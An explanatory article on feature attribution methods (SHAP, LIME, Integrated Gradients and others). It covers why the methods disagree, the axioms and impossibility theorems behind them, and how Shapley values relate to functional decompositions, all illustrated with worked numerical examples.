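# Impossibility theorems and unifying frameworks for feature attribution methods

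## What feature attributions are and how they disagree

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a machine-learning model, meant to measure how much each input contributed to one prediction. People use attributions to explain models that are too large or too complex to read directly. The best-known methods for computing them are SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, which often give different answers about the same prediction. Theorists have responded with unifying frameworks and impossibility theorems. The frameworks express the methods in a common mathematical language, which shows the choices that separate them. The theorems prove that no method can have certain combinations of desirable properties. When an automated system refuses someone a loan, that person often has a legal right to reasons, and lenders may use attributions to provide them.

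### A model, a prediction and an attribution

A trained model is a function fitted to past examples. A lender, for instance, gathers records of old loans, each with some facts about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm adjusts a function f until its output matches the records well. The d facts about each borrower are the features, x = (x₁, …, x_d). The number f(x) for a new applicant is the prediction, say a probability of default.

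Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a model from a public set of 32,581 loan applications. It combines four tree-based learners and a neural network through another small network, so nobody can tell from its parameters why it made a given prediction. One of their test cases is a 34-year-old renter with an income of 92,000 dollars who asks to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The model predicts a 94% probability of default. The attribution gives the loan amount +0.33, age −0.01, income −0.06 and the venture purpose −0.07, where a positive score means that the feature raised the predicted risk. The loan amount therefore had the largest effect, and this applicant's income slightly lowered the predicted risk.

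The scores are an average of SHAP and LIME results, rescaled to a common range, and the two methods rank this model's features differently. The scores are therefore not a record of what happened inside the model, though they look like one.

Most attribution methods also need a baseline, which is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, against which they compare the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices, including a vector of zeros, the population average and a sample from the training data. Below, x′ stands for a single baseline input.

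### Six methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the function in the direction of each feature:

∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

The gradient for feature i gives the change in output per unit of change in that feature, for very small changes. It requires a smooth model. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and is not useful as an attribution.

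Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. This turns a rate into an amount, much as multiplying speed by time gives distance.

Occlusion makes no use of slopes. It swaps one feature for its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records how far the output falls:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates many altered copies z of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model g, usually linear, to the results. In the form that Pratama and Tseng use, the fitted g minimises

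Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−‖z − x‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to x, σ sets how quickly it falls with distance, and the penalty Ω(g) keeps g simple. The coefficients of g are the attribution. The user has to choose the altered copies and their weights, which together make up the neighbourhood on which g is supposed to match f.

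SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Here the features are the team. The method needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in a set S are known. The plainest version keeps the features in S at the applicant's values and sets all the others to the baseline. The score of feature i is then

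φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the gain from adding feature i to the features already in S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Put less formally: reveal the features one at a time in random order, note how much the output moves when feature i arrives, and average over all orders. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so in practice one mostly estimates the sum from a sample, and KernelSHAP is a common algorithm for doing so.

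Integrated Gradients returns to slopes but collects them along a whole path. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the slope along the way and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

### One function, five answers

A function of two features is enough to pull these methods apart. Take

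f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂

at the input (1, 2), with baseline (0, 0). The output is 2 + 12 = 14 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

The slope in x₁ is 12·x₁·x₂, which is 24 at this input. The slope in x₂ is 1 + 6·x₁², which is 7. Multiplying the slopes by the inputs 1 and 2 gives 24 and 14. For occlusion, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 12, to 2, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 14, to 0.

With two features, SHAP averages each feature's gain over two orderings. If x₁ is added first, the output goes from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(1, 0) = 0, a gain of 0. If it is added second, the output goes from f(0, 2) = 2 to f(1, 2) = 14, a gain of 12, so its average is 6. For x₂, the two gains are 2 and 14, and the average is 8.

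For Integrated Gradients, the point a fraction α of the way along the line is (α, 2α). The slope in x₁ there is 24α², which averages 8 over the line. Since x₁ changes by 1, its score is 8 × 1 = 8. The slope in x₂ is 1 + 6α², which averages 3. Since x₂ changes by 2, its score is 3 × 2 = 6.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 24 | 7 | 31 | x₁ |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 14 | 38 | x₁ |
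| Occlusion | 12 | 14 | 26 | x₂ |
| SHAP | 6 | 8 | 14 | x₂ |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 6 | 14 | x₁ |

The table has no row for LIME because its result depends on the choice of neighbourhood. With no penalty term, a very tight cloud of points around (1, 2) yields coefficients close to the gradient, (24, 7). An equally weighted fit to the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2) yields coefficients of (6, 4). Multiplying these by the features' distances from the baseline, 1 and 2, gives (6, 8), the same as SHAP.

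The most important disagreement in the table is between SHAP and Integrated Gradients, in the last two rows. Both divide the 14 points exactly among the features, a property called completeness, but they rank different features first. The first three methods lack this property, which might be a reason to dismiss their scores. Sampling, noise and uncertainty about the model can't explain the disagreement, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both calculated exactly from a known formula, using the same baseline. An applicant who asked for the main reason behind this score would be given x₁ under one method and x₂ under the other.

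### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists about what they would count as a disagreement between two explanations, and 21 of them (84%) said they regularly ran into such disagreements. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite the 84% figure as the result of a large practitioner study, though it comes from these 25 interviews.

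Out of the interviews came six measures. Four of them look only at the k features with the largest scores, ignoring sign when they pick them:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that both explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts a common feature only if it holds the same position in both.
- Sign agreement counts it only if both explanations give it the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement demands the same position and the same sign.

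The other two work on any set of features a user cares about. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

In the example above, SHAP and Integrated Gradients score 0 on feature agreement for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2, since there are only two features. Their rank correlation is −1. The gradient and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on all six measures, although one returns (24, 7) and the other (8, 6). The measures compare the order and sign of attributions but not their size. This suits a lender who must name the main reasons for a refusal, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to know how much each reason weighed.

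Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used four datasets. Two were tabular: COMPAS, which has seven features on 4,937 criminal defendants and a risk score to predict, and German Credit, which has twenty features on 1,000 loan applicants. The other two were a collection of news sentences sorted by topic and a standard set of photographs. They used logistic regression, tree ensembles and a modest neural network for the tabular data, an LSTM (an older kind of text network) for the news, and the image network ResNet-18 for the photographs. These models were ordinary for their time but are small by present standards.

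On the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because its twenty features allow far more orderings than the seven in COMPAS. On news text, where every word is a feature, rank agreement among the top 11 words fell below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches of each image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

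In the tabular results, the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but every pairing across the two groups disagreed strongly. This split probably comes from the methods' formulas rather than random error. The first two methods measure a rate of change, while the other two multiply a rate by the feature's value or by its distance from the baseline. A feature with a steep slope and a small value can therefore rank high under the first pair and low under the second.

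In a separate online study, 25 participants, about half of them from industry, compared pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. In 68% of responses, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked cases with various levels of disagreement, so this figure is not an estimate of how common disagreement is. When participants saw a disagreement that involved KernelSHAP, they chose KernelSHAP about two times in three. Of the 14 people who answered a question about how they settle such conflicts in their own work, 86% described ad hoc rules of thumb or said they were unsure.

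### Newer measurements

The disagreement has persisted since 2022, even though the models have changed. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on their credit model by averaging each feature's scores over a sample of applicants. The two methods shared eight of their ten top features but only one of their top three. Kendall's rank correlation (also on a scale from −1 to 1) was 0.43 on the eight shared features, too low to rule out chance with so few features. LIME ranked outright home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh out of seventeen. Part of the gap may come from the samples, since SHAP covered 100 applicants and LIME covered 50. Still, a lender reporting the leading factor in its model would give a different answer depending on which method it used.

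*A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* compares attributions for single predictions on 200 small pictures of clothing. The average rank correlation was 0.63 between Integrated Gradients and LIME, 0.37 between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.22 between LIME and SHAP. But which two methods agree best depends on the measure. By overlap among the top tenth of pixels, Integrated Gradients came closest to SHAP rather than LIME.

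Attribution methods sometimes agree strongly. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, which studies models that infer gaze direction from electrical signals around the eyes, reports rank correlations between SHAP and LIME of 0.72 to 0.83 for three tree ensembles. The correlation was 0.24 for a single decision tree, the simplest of the four models. This doesn't fit well with a suggestion by Krishna and colleagues, who saw more disagreement on neural networks than on logistic regression and thought disagreement might grow with model complexity. However, the gaze study compares LIME's explanations of selected samples with SHAP's overall ranking, so its correlations reflect both how well the methods agree and how well explanations of individual samples match an overall ranking.

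### Wrong answers, or answers to different questions

This disagreement can be understood in two ways. Each prediction may have one true explanation, in which case the methods that depart from it are wrong. Or each method may correctly compute a different quantity, and the confusion comes from calling all of these quantities "importance". Both ideas appear in the paper by Krishna and colleagues. They write of methods producing "differently false explanations" of complex models, which presupposes a true one. In their closing discussion, they cite later work by Han and colleagues, who showed that such methods all fit simple approximations to the model, but over different neighbourhoods.

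Some disagreement is error. Elangovan and Ting cite a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation, a method for images, behaves like an edge detector whatever the model has learned. An explanation that stays the same when the model is scrambled is, by any definition, wrong as an explanation of that model. Sampling also causes errors, since two runs that estimate the same values but rank the features differently cannot both be right. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares repeated runs of KernelSHAP on the same input. On a credit dataset, between 10% and 65% of comparisons showed more turnover in the top three features than a randomised benchmark, even though the scores as a whole had barely changed.

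However, error of this kind does not explain the main findings. Krishna and colleagues increased their samples until the explanations stopped changing, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, and the disagreement remained. The two-feature example involves no estimation. Without its second term, the function is f = x₂, and gradient times input, occlusion, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all return (0, 2). The methods disagree only about the other term, 6·x₁²·x₂, which contributes 12 points that neither feature produces alone. SHAP splits the 12 evenly, while Integrated Gradients gives 8 to x₁ and 4 to x₂ because x₁ is squared in that term. The function itself does not determine which split is right.

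Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, make the same point for a broad class of methods that work by removing features. They trace disagreement to how a method handles joint effects of this kind and how it handles correlated features. Where neither is present, the explanations coincide. Their algorithm divides the data into regions with as little of either as possible, and the methods agree more closely within those regions. If the disagreement came from a defective method, we would not expect it to shrink in just those regions. Elangovan and Ting likewise attribute the conflicts among image methods to different mathematical objectives. In their experiment, the choice of attribution method changed which of three chest X-ray networks appeared to keep its explanations most stable during further training. One method ranked InceptionV3 first, and another ranked DenseNet201 first.

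Weaker evidence comes from Silva's *Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection* (2025), which found no correlation between how much methods agreed and how well their explanations scored on two measures of quality. We would expect some correlation if disagreement were mainly a symptom of bad explanations. But quality measures also conflict with one another, so results from two of them are limited evidence. Silva also found that the methods disagreed most on cases where the model performed markedly worse, which neither account obviously predicts.

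Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that an explanation of a single prediction is too limited a tool for an arbitrarily complicated function, whichever method produces it. They therefore also do not blame "bad" algorithms. A method may correctly compute what it was designed to compute and still give the user almost no information about how the model behaves on other inputs.

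If the methods were noisy measurements of one quantity, averaging them would make sense, and Pratama and Tseng designed their credit system on that assumption. After measuring how differently SHAP and LIME ranked the features, they concluded that the averaged ranking was a by-product of how they had rescaled the scores rather than a consensus. If the methods measure different things, the user first has to decide which of those things to ask for. Sarpong and Commey therefore think that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, and would instead ask which axioms, or formal requirements, the user wants an attribution to meet. However, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) point out in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that choosing axioms often leaves more than one method. Several methods can meet the same axioms, even axioms that are supposed to single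 out one method, and still contradict each other in practice.

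## The axioms behind attribution methods and why they do not pick one

SHAP and Integrated Gradients each have a theorem showing that no other method satisfies a certain list of axioms. The two lists look almost the same, yet the methods rank the features of the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂, in opposite orders. The theorems are compatible because the lists differ in small but important ways, and because each theorem assumes a choice that the user still has to make.

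### Four axioms

Four axioms appear in most of the lists. Each can be tested quickly on the example function at the input (1, 2) with baseline (0, 0), where SHAP gives (6, 8) and Integrated Gradients gives (8, 6).

- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the baseline. Both methods pass, since their scores total 14.
- Linearity: the attribution of a·f + b·g is a times the attribution of f plus b times that of g. Integrated Gradients gives (0, 2) for the first term of the function and (8, 4) for the second, which add up to its (8, 6) for the whole.
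- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on scores zero. The first term, x₂, does not depend on x₁, and both methods give x₁ a zero there.
- Symmetry: two features that play the same role get the same score. Without the square, the second term would be 6·x₁·x₂, and at the input (1, 1) each feature would have to get 3.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker form of linearity. It applies only to models without interactions, which are sums f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d) of functions of one feature each. In such a model, feature j must get the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. The example function has an interaction, so the weaker form does not restrict its scores, and even (14, 0) would be allowed. Any method that satisfies completeness, dummy and the usual form of linearity also satisfies the weaker form, so a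 theorem that assumes only the weaker form covers more methods.

Symmetry also has two forms, which explain the disagreement on the example. For Integrated Gradients, two features are symmetric if swapping them leaves the function unchanged, and they must get equal scores if they also have equal values in the input and in the baseline. Shapley's form uses the value function v, and two features are symmetric if adding either one to any set of the others changes v by the same amount. Swapping the features in 6·x₁²·x₂ changes the function, so the first form does not apply, and Integrated Gradients can split the 12 points into 8 and 4. But v is 0 unless both features are included, when it is 12, so the features are symmetric by Shapley's form and each must get 6. The square makes no difference to v, which uses only outputs with each feature at its baseline or actual value.

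### Shapley's theorem

Shapley proved that, for a given value function, exactly one rule satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. The example shows how the proof works. Its v is 2 when only x₂ is known, 14 when both features are known, and 0 otherwise. This v is the sum of two simpler value functions, one that equals 2 whenever x₂ is known and one that equals 12 only when both features are known. Dummy and completeness require scores of (0, 2) for the first function. Symmetry and completeness require (6, 6) for the second. By linearity, the scores for v are (6, 8). Every value function can be split into simple functions of this kind, so the same steps determine the scores in general.

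All of the axioms are needed to single out the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, claimed that a related set of axioms does so without symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) refuted this in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, using the product x₁·x₂·x₃ as a counterexample. Always revealing the features in that order gives scores of (0, 0, 1) at (1, 1, 1) instead of a third each, and the remaining axioms still hold. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a corrected version of the claim that restores a restricted form of symmetry.

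Linearity is the most contested of the four. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and dummy. Without linearity, a method could give dummy features zero and split the total equally among the others, which yields (7, 7) on the example. Linearity is hard to give up for linear models, because this rule would give every feature that matters the same score, whatever its coefficient. But Kumar et al. show that Shapley values are just as uninformative for a product of d independent features that average zero, because each feature gets f(x)/d even if one value is far larger than the rest.

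Linearity also gives many different games the same scores. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that one can alter any game with three or more players to change the best order for adding them without changing their Shapley values.

### The claim for Integrated Gradients

A path method moves from the baseline to the input along some path and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argued for Integrated Gradients, the path method that uses a straight line, with two claims that turned out to be false as stated. The first was that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. The second was that Integrated Gradients is the only path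 method that preserves symmetry.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, refuted the second. Symmetry restricts the path only where two features have the same starting value and the same ending value, so the path can curve in all other cases. Their counterexample follows the curve (t², t² + t) from (0, 0) to (1, 2), which gives attributions of (8.8, 5.2) on the example function. Symmetry also permits the curve (t, 2t²), which gives (6, 8), the same as SHAP. Lerma and Lucas still favour the straight line because it is the simplest choice.

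The first claim came from the economics of cost sharing, where extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that neither condition holds for neural networks. Without them, a method whose path doubles back on itself satisfies all four axioms, even though it can give a feature a negative score when the output never falls. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, that rules out such scores. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy it along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never double back. SHAP with a single baseline is the average over all the paths that switch one feature at a time, so the repaired theorem admits SHAP as well as integrated gradients.

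Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that Shapley's rule also satisfies their axioms if attributions can be averaged over paths. Their example was the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole output, while Shapley's rule splits it evenly between the two inputs. They called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that Integrated Gradients is unique under stronger axioms. One result adds affine scale invariance, which requires a temperature to get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The path then has the same shape between any two end points, which excludes the curves above. A second uses proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs if the model depends only on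 their sum and the baseline is zero. A third compares the slopes of different features. The fourth requires a product of powers to be divided in proportion to the exponents. In x₁²·x₂, two of the three factors are x₁, which explains the split of 8 to 4. Shapley's rule would divide even x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ equally, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider naive.

The fourth result comes close to assuming its conclusion, since anyone who prefers SHAP's equal split will reject the exponent rule. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, and expect some uses to require axioms that exclude Integrated Gradients. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) presents a rival method with curved paths and proves that it is the only path method to satisfy a different axiom.

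### One theorem, many Shapley values

Shapley's theorem is correct, but it requires a value function, and a trained model does not come with one. Sundararajan and Najmi list published methods that define the value function differently. Each definition gives unique Shapley values, but the values differ widely from one method to another.

The axioms can also lose their intended meaning, because Shapley's theorem guarantees them for v but people read them as statements about the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which v(S) is the average output over the training examples that match the input on the features in S. The model is y², which ignores a second feature x. In nearly all of the training examples x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, equally often, but one rare example has x = 5 and y = 5. The average output is about 2.5, and the output for the rare example is 25. Either x = 5 or y =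 5 is enough to identify the rare example, so the two features split the difference of about 22.5 equally. Feature x gets about 11.25 although the model never uses it, which violates the dummy axiom for f even though the axiom holds for v.

The same thing happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but all seven still got non-zero scores.

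Their remedy is to fix a single baseline and state the axioms for f itself. But infinitely many methods satisfy the four basic axioms in that form, so uniqueness requires more axioms. Adding affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity leaves only Shapley's rule. Demand monotonicity means that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value never lowers its score. Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality leaves only Integrated Gradients, though Lundstrom and colleagues found that this proof, too, needs non-decreasing positivity. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley's rule gives 170 and 46. Demand monotonicity and proportionality both sound reasonable, but no method can satisfy both along with the other axioms.

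The scores also depend on the choice of which features to list, as Kumar and colleagues show with a duplicated feature. Suppose that the example function's data contain a third feature, x₃, that always equals x₂, and that v has the same value when either one is known as when both are. The scores change from (6, 8) to (8, 3, 3). x₁ now has the highest score, although the model's output is unchanged on every input that can occur. Kumar and colleagues imagine a fairness audit in which one of the duplicates is a sensitive attribute and the other is not. The audit's result would depend on whether the auditor counted them as one feature or two.

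*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) concludes that the choice of value function matters most, because the axioms govern only how to combine the function's values and cannot correct a bad function. It treats only one axiom as critical, completeness, which ties the scores to the prediction but conflicts with another natural requirement.

### Completeness against local weights

Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the output within region i is a linear function wᵢ·x + bᵢ. It seems natural to explain a linear function by its weights. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) therefore consider attributions that depend only on wᵢ and bᵢ within each region, a property they call weak dependence. The gradient has this property. They prove that no attribution can satisfy both weak dependence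 and completeness.

The proof for completeness as defined above uses a fixed baseline and two inputs in the same region with different outputs. Such inputs exist unless all the weights there are zero. By weak dependence, both inputs get the same scores, so their totals are equal. By completeness, the totals must differ by as much as the outputs do, which is a contradiction. For example, if f(x) = 3x and the baseline is 0, completeness requires a score of 3 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 2, but weak dependence requires the two scores to be equal.

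Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result because they define completeness more broadly. They call an attribution S(x) complete if there is a fixed function φ such that φ(S(x), x) = f(x) for every model f and input x, so the scores need not sum to any particular value. A second version of the definition recovers f(x) − f(x′) from the scores at the input and at the baseline, and it includes every method that is complete in the ordinary sense. The gradient of 3x satisfies this version, since 3·(x − x′) is the required difference, so the short proof no longer works.

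Their proof instead relies on counting dimensions. A linear function of d features has d weights and a bias, while an attribution has only d scores, so two different linear functions must share the same scores. Given those scores, φ would have to return both w·x + b and w̃·x + b̃ throughout the region, which is impossible unless the two functions are identical. The argument tacitly assumes that the scores vary continuously with the weights and bias. Without continuity, a method could encode the bias in the decimal digits of the scores, though such scores would be useless as an explanation.

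The wider theorem has exceptions. In a network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) without biases, the output equals the sum of gradient times input, so the gradient is enough to recover it. The bias also cancels out of f(x) − f(x′) when the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region. Neither case is an exception under the ordinary definition, which requires the scores themselves to add up.

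A complete method must therefore take account of more than the model's behaviour around the input. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

| Input | Slopes at the input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
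| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three inputs, but the ranking reverses between the first and the last. Bilodeau and colleagues later used this dependence on distant behaviour to show how complete and linear methods can mislead users about the effects of small changes.

### Fair shares and true beliefs

Defenders of the axioms often appeal to fairness. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) presents Shapley's axioms as minimal requirements of fairness and consistency. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) derives from them properties that a fair explanation should have, such as giving no importance to unused features. This reasoning makes sense in game theory, where partners who contributed equally have a claim to equal shares and the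 shares must add up to the profit.

Features have no such claims, so giving x₁ 6 points instead of 8 harms no one. The person reading an explanation wants to learn something true about the model, which a fair division does not guarantee. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the only feature gets a score of 2. This division is trivially fair because there is only one feature. The output is at its maximum at x = 1, so any change to x would lower it, but someone who sees a positive score for an above-average value may infer that increasing x would raise the output further.

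Some of the axioms can be justified without appealing to fairness. If the dummy axiom holds for f itself, an attribution cannot credit a feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness for cases where the model's numerical output itself matters, such as an insurance premium. A similar argument for dividing an interaction equally is harder to find.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also rejects the idea that Shapley values are the only correct explanation. It compares them with the smallest sets of features sufficient for a prediction and finds that the two can differ even for a trivial model. Shapley values describe average importance over a neighbourhood of the input, while the smallest sufficient sets describe what the model uses on that input alone. The thesis regards both as equally valid explanations.

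## Shapley values as shares of main effects and interactions

Shapley's theorem leaves the choice of value function to the user, and it is hard to tell from the axioms what the resulting scores measure. Writing the model as a sum of simpler functions, some depending on one feature and others on several, makes the scores easier to interpret. Every Shapley value is a sum of fixed shares of these functions. Choosing a value function therefore means choosing how to split the model into parts, a problem statisticians have studied since the 1940s.

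### Why a constraint is needed

A functional decomposition writes a model as a constant, plus a function of each single feature, plus a function of each pair, and so on up to a function of all d features:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x)

The functions of one feature are the main effects, and the functions of several features are the interactions. The example function, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂, can be split into these in more than one way. One split follows the formula as written, with x₂ as the main effect and 6·x₁²·x₂ as the interaction. Another takes 3·x₂ as the main effect and 6·x₁²·x₂ − 2·x₂ as the interaction. At the input (1, 2), the main effect of x₂ is 2 and the interaction is 12 in the first split, while in the second they are 6 and 8. The main effect of x₁ is 0 in both. Both splits add up to the same output on every input, so we cannot choose between them from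 the model's outputs.

With a single baseline of (0, 0), a natural constraint removes this freedom by requiring each part to be zero whenever one of its features is at its baseline value. The interaction 6·x₁²·x₂ − 2·x₂ violates this constraint, because it equals −2·x₂ when x₁ is 0. Only the split with main effects of 0 and 2 satisfies it.

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948 for independent features, uses averages instead. Each part must average zero over any one of its features. Suppose x₁ is 0 or 1 and x₂ is 0 or 2, independently and with equal probability. The outputs at the four possible points are 0, 0, 2 and 14, so the constant is their average, 4. The output averages 7 when x₁ = 1, so the main effect of x₁ there is 7 − 4 = 3. It averages 8 when x₂ = 2, so the main effect of x₂ there is 8 − 4 = 4. The interaction is the rest of the prediction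 at (1, 2), which is 14 − 4 − 3 − 4 = 3.

The name refers to how the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the model when the features are independent, because the parts are then uncorrelated. Here the main effects have variances of 9 and 16 and the interaction has a variance of 9, which add up to the model's variance of 34.

### One formula for both splits

Both splits follow from the same formula, with different value functions. For a value function v, the part that belongs to a set S of features is

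f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L)

where the sum runs over every subset L of S, including S itself and the empty set. For two features this is v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). Mathematicians call this inclusion-exclusion sum the Möbius transform of v. Game theorists call f_S the Harsanyi dividend, which is the value that a group produces beyond what its smaller subgroups already produce.

With the single baseline, the interaction in the example is 14 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 12. If v is instead the average output given the known features, the interaction is 14 − 7 − 8 + 4 = 3, the same as in functional ANOVA. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) points out that the dividends add up to the prediction for any value function, but are functional ANOVA effects only if the averages treat the features as independent. Earlier versions of the paper left that condition unclear.

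### The sharing identity

Because each dividend is what a group adds beyond its subgroups, v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all the subsets of S. Now reveal the features one at a time in random order, as in the definition of the Shapley value. The dividend of a group enters the total when the last member of the group appears, and it counts towards that member's gain. Each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each receives an equal share. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore

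φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ · Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ · Σ fᵢⱼₖ + … + (1/d) · f₁₂…d

where the sums run over the pairs, triples and larger groups that include i. A feature gets its whole main effect and an equal share of every interaction that it takes part in.

In the example, the main effects are 0 and 2 and the interaction is 12. Each feature gets its main effect plus half the interaction, which gives 0 + 6 = 6 and 2 + 6 = 8, the SHAP scores found earlier. In the functional ANOVA decomposition, the main effects are 3 and 4 and the interaction is 3, so the scores are 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. They add up to 10, which is the prediction of 14 minus the average of 4.

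The identity is older than SHAP. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, trace it to a 1997 game theory paper by Michel Grabisch and list several groups that rediscovered it. Gevaert and Saeys (2022), in *PDD-SHAP*, prove that it holds for any functional decomposition and use it to save computing time. They fit small regression trees to a model's main effects and low-order interactions, then compute Shapley values for any number of predictions from the fitted trees. In their tests on five datasets, main effects and pairwise interactions were usually enough to explain about 90% or more of the variance in Shapley values estimated by sampling. On California housing data, fitting the trees and computing 1,000 explanations took about a fortieth of the time the fastest sampling method needed.

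### A decomposition for every value function

Bordt and von Luxburg also prove that decompositions correspond one to one with value functions, provided that v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S and equals the prediction when S contains every feature. The Möbius transform converts each such value function into its decomposition, and adding up the parts of the decomposition that involve only features in S gives back v(S).

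The rejected split of the example function, with a main effect of 3·x₂, therefore has its own value function, and its Shapley values, (4, 10), satisfy all of Shapley's axioms. Disagreeing about which value function is right thus also means disagreeing about what should count as a main effect.

A generalized additive model of order n can be written without interactions among more than n features. Models of order 1 are easy to interpret because a user can plot the main effect of each feature as a curve. Bordt and von Luxburg connect Shapley values with generalized additive models by defining n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to n features. The 1-Shapley values are the ordinary Shapley values, and the d-Shapley values, where d is the total number of features, are the full decomposition into main effects and interactions. For n between 1 and d, the method includes interactions among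 more than n features in the scores of smaller groups.

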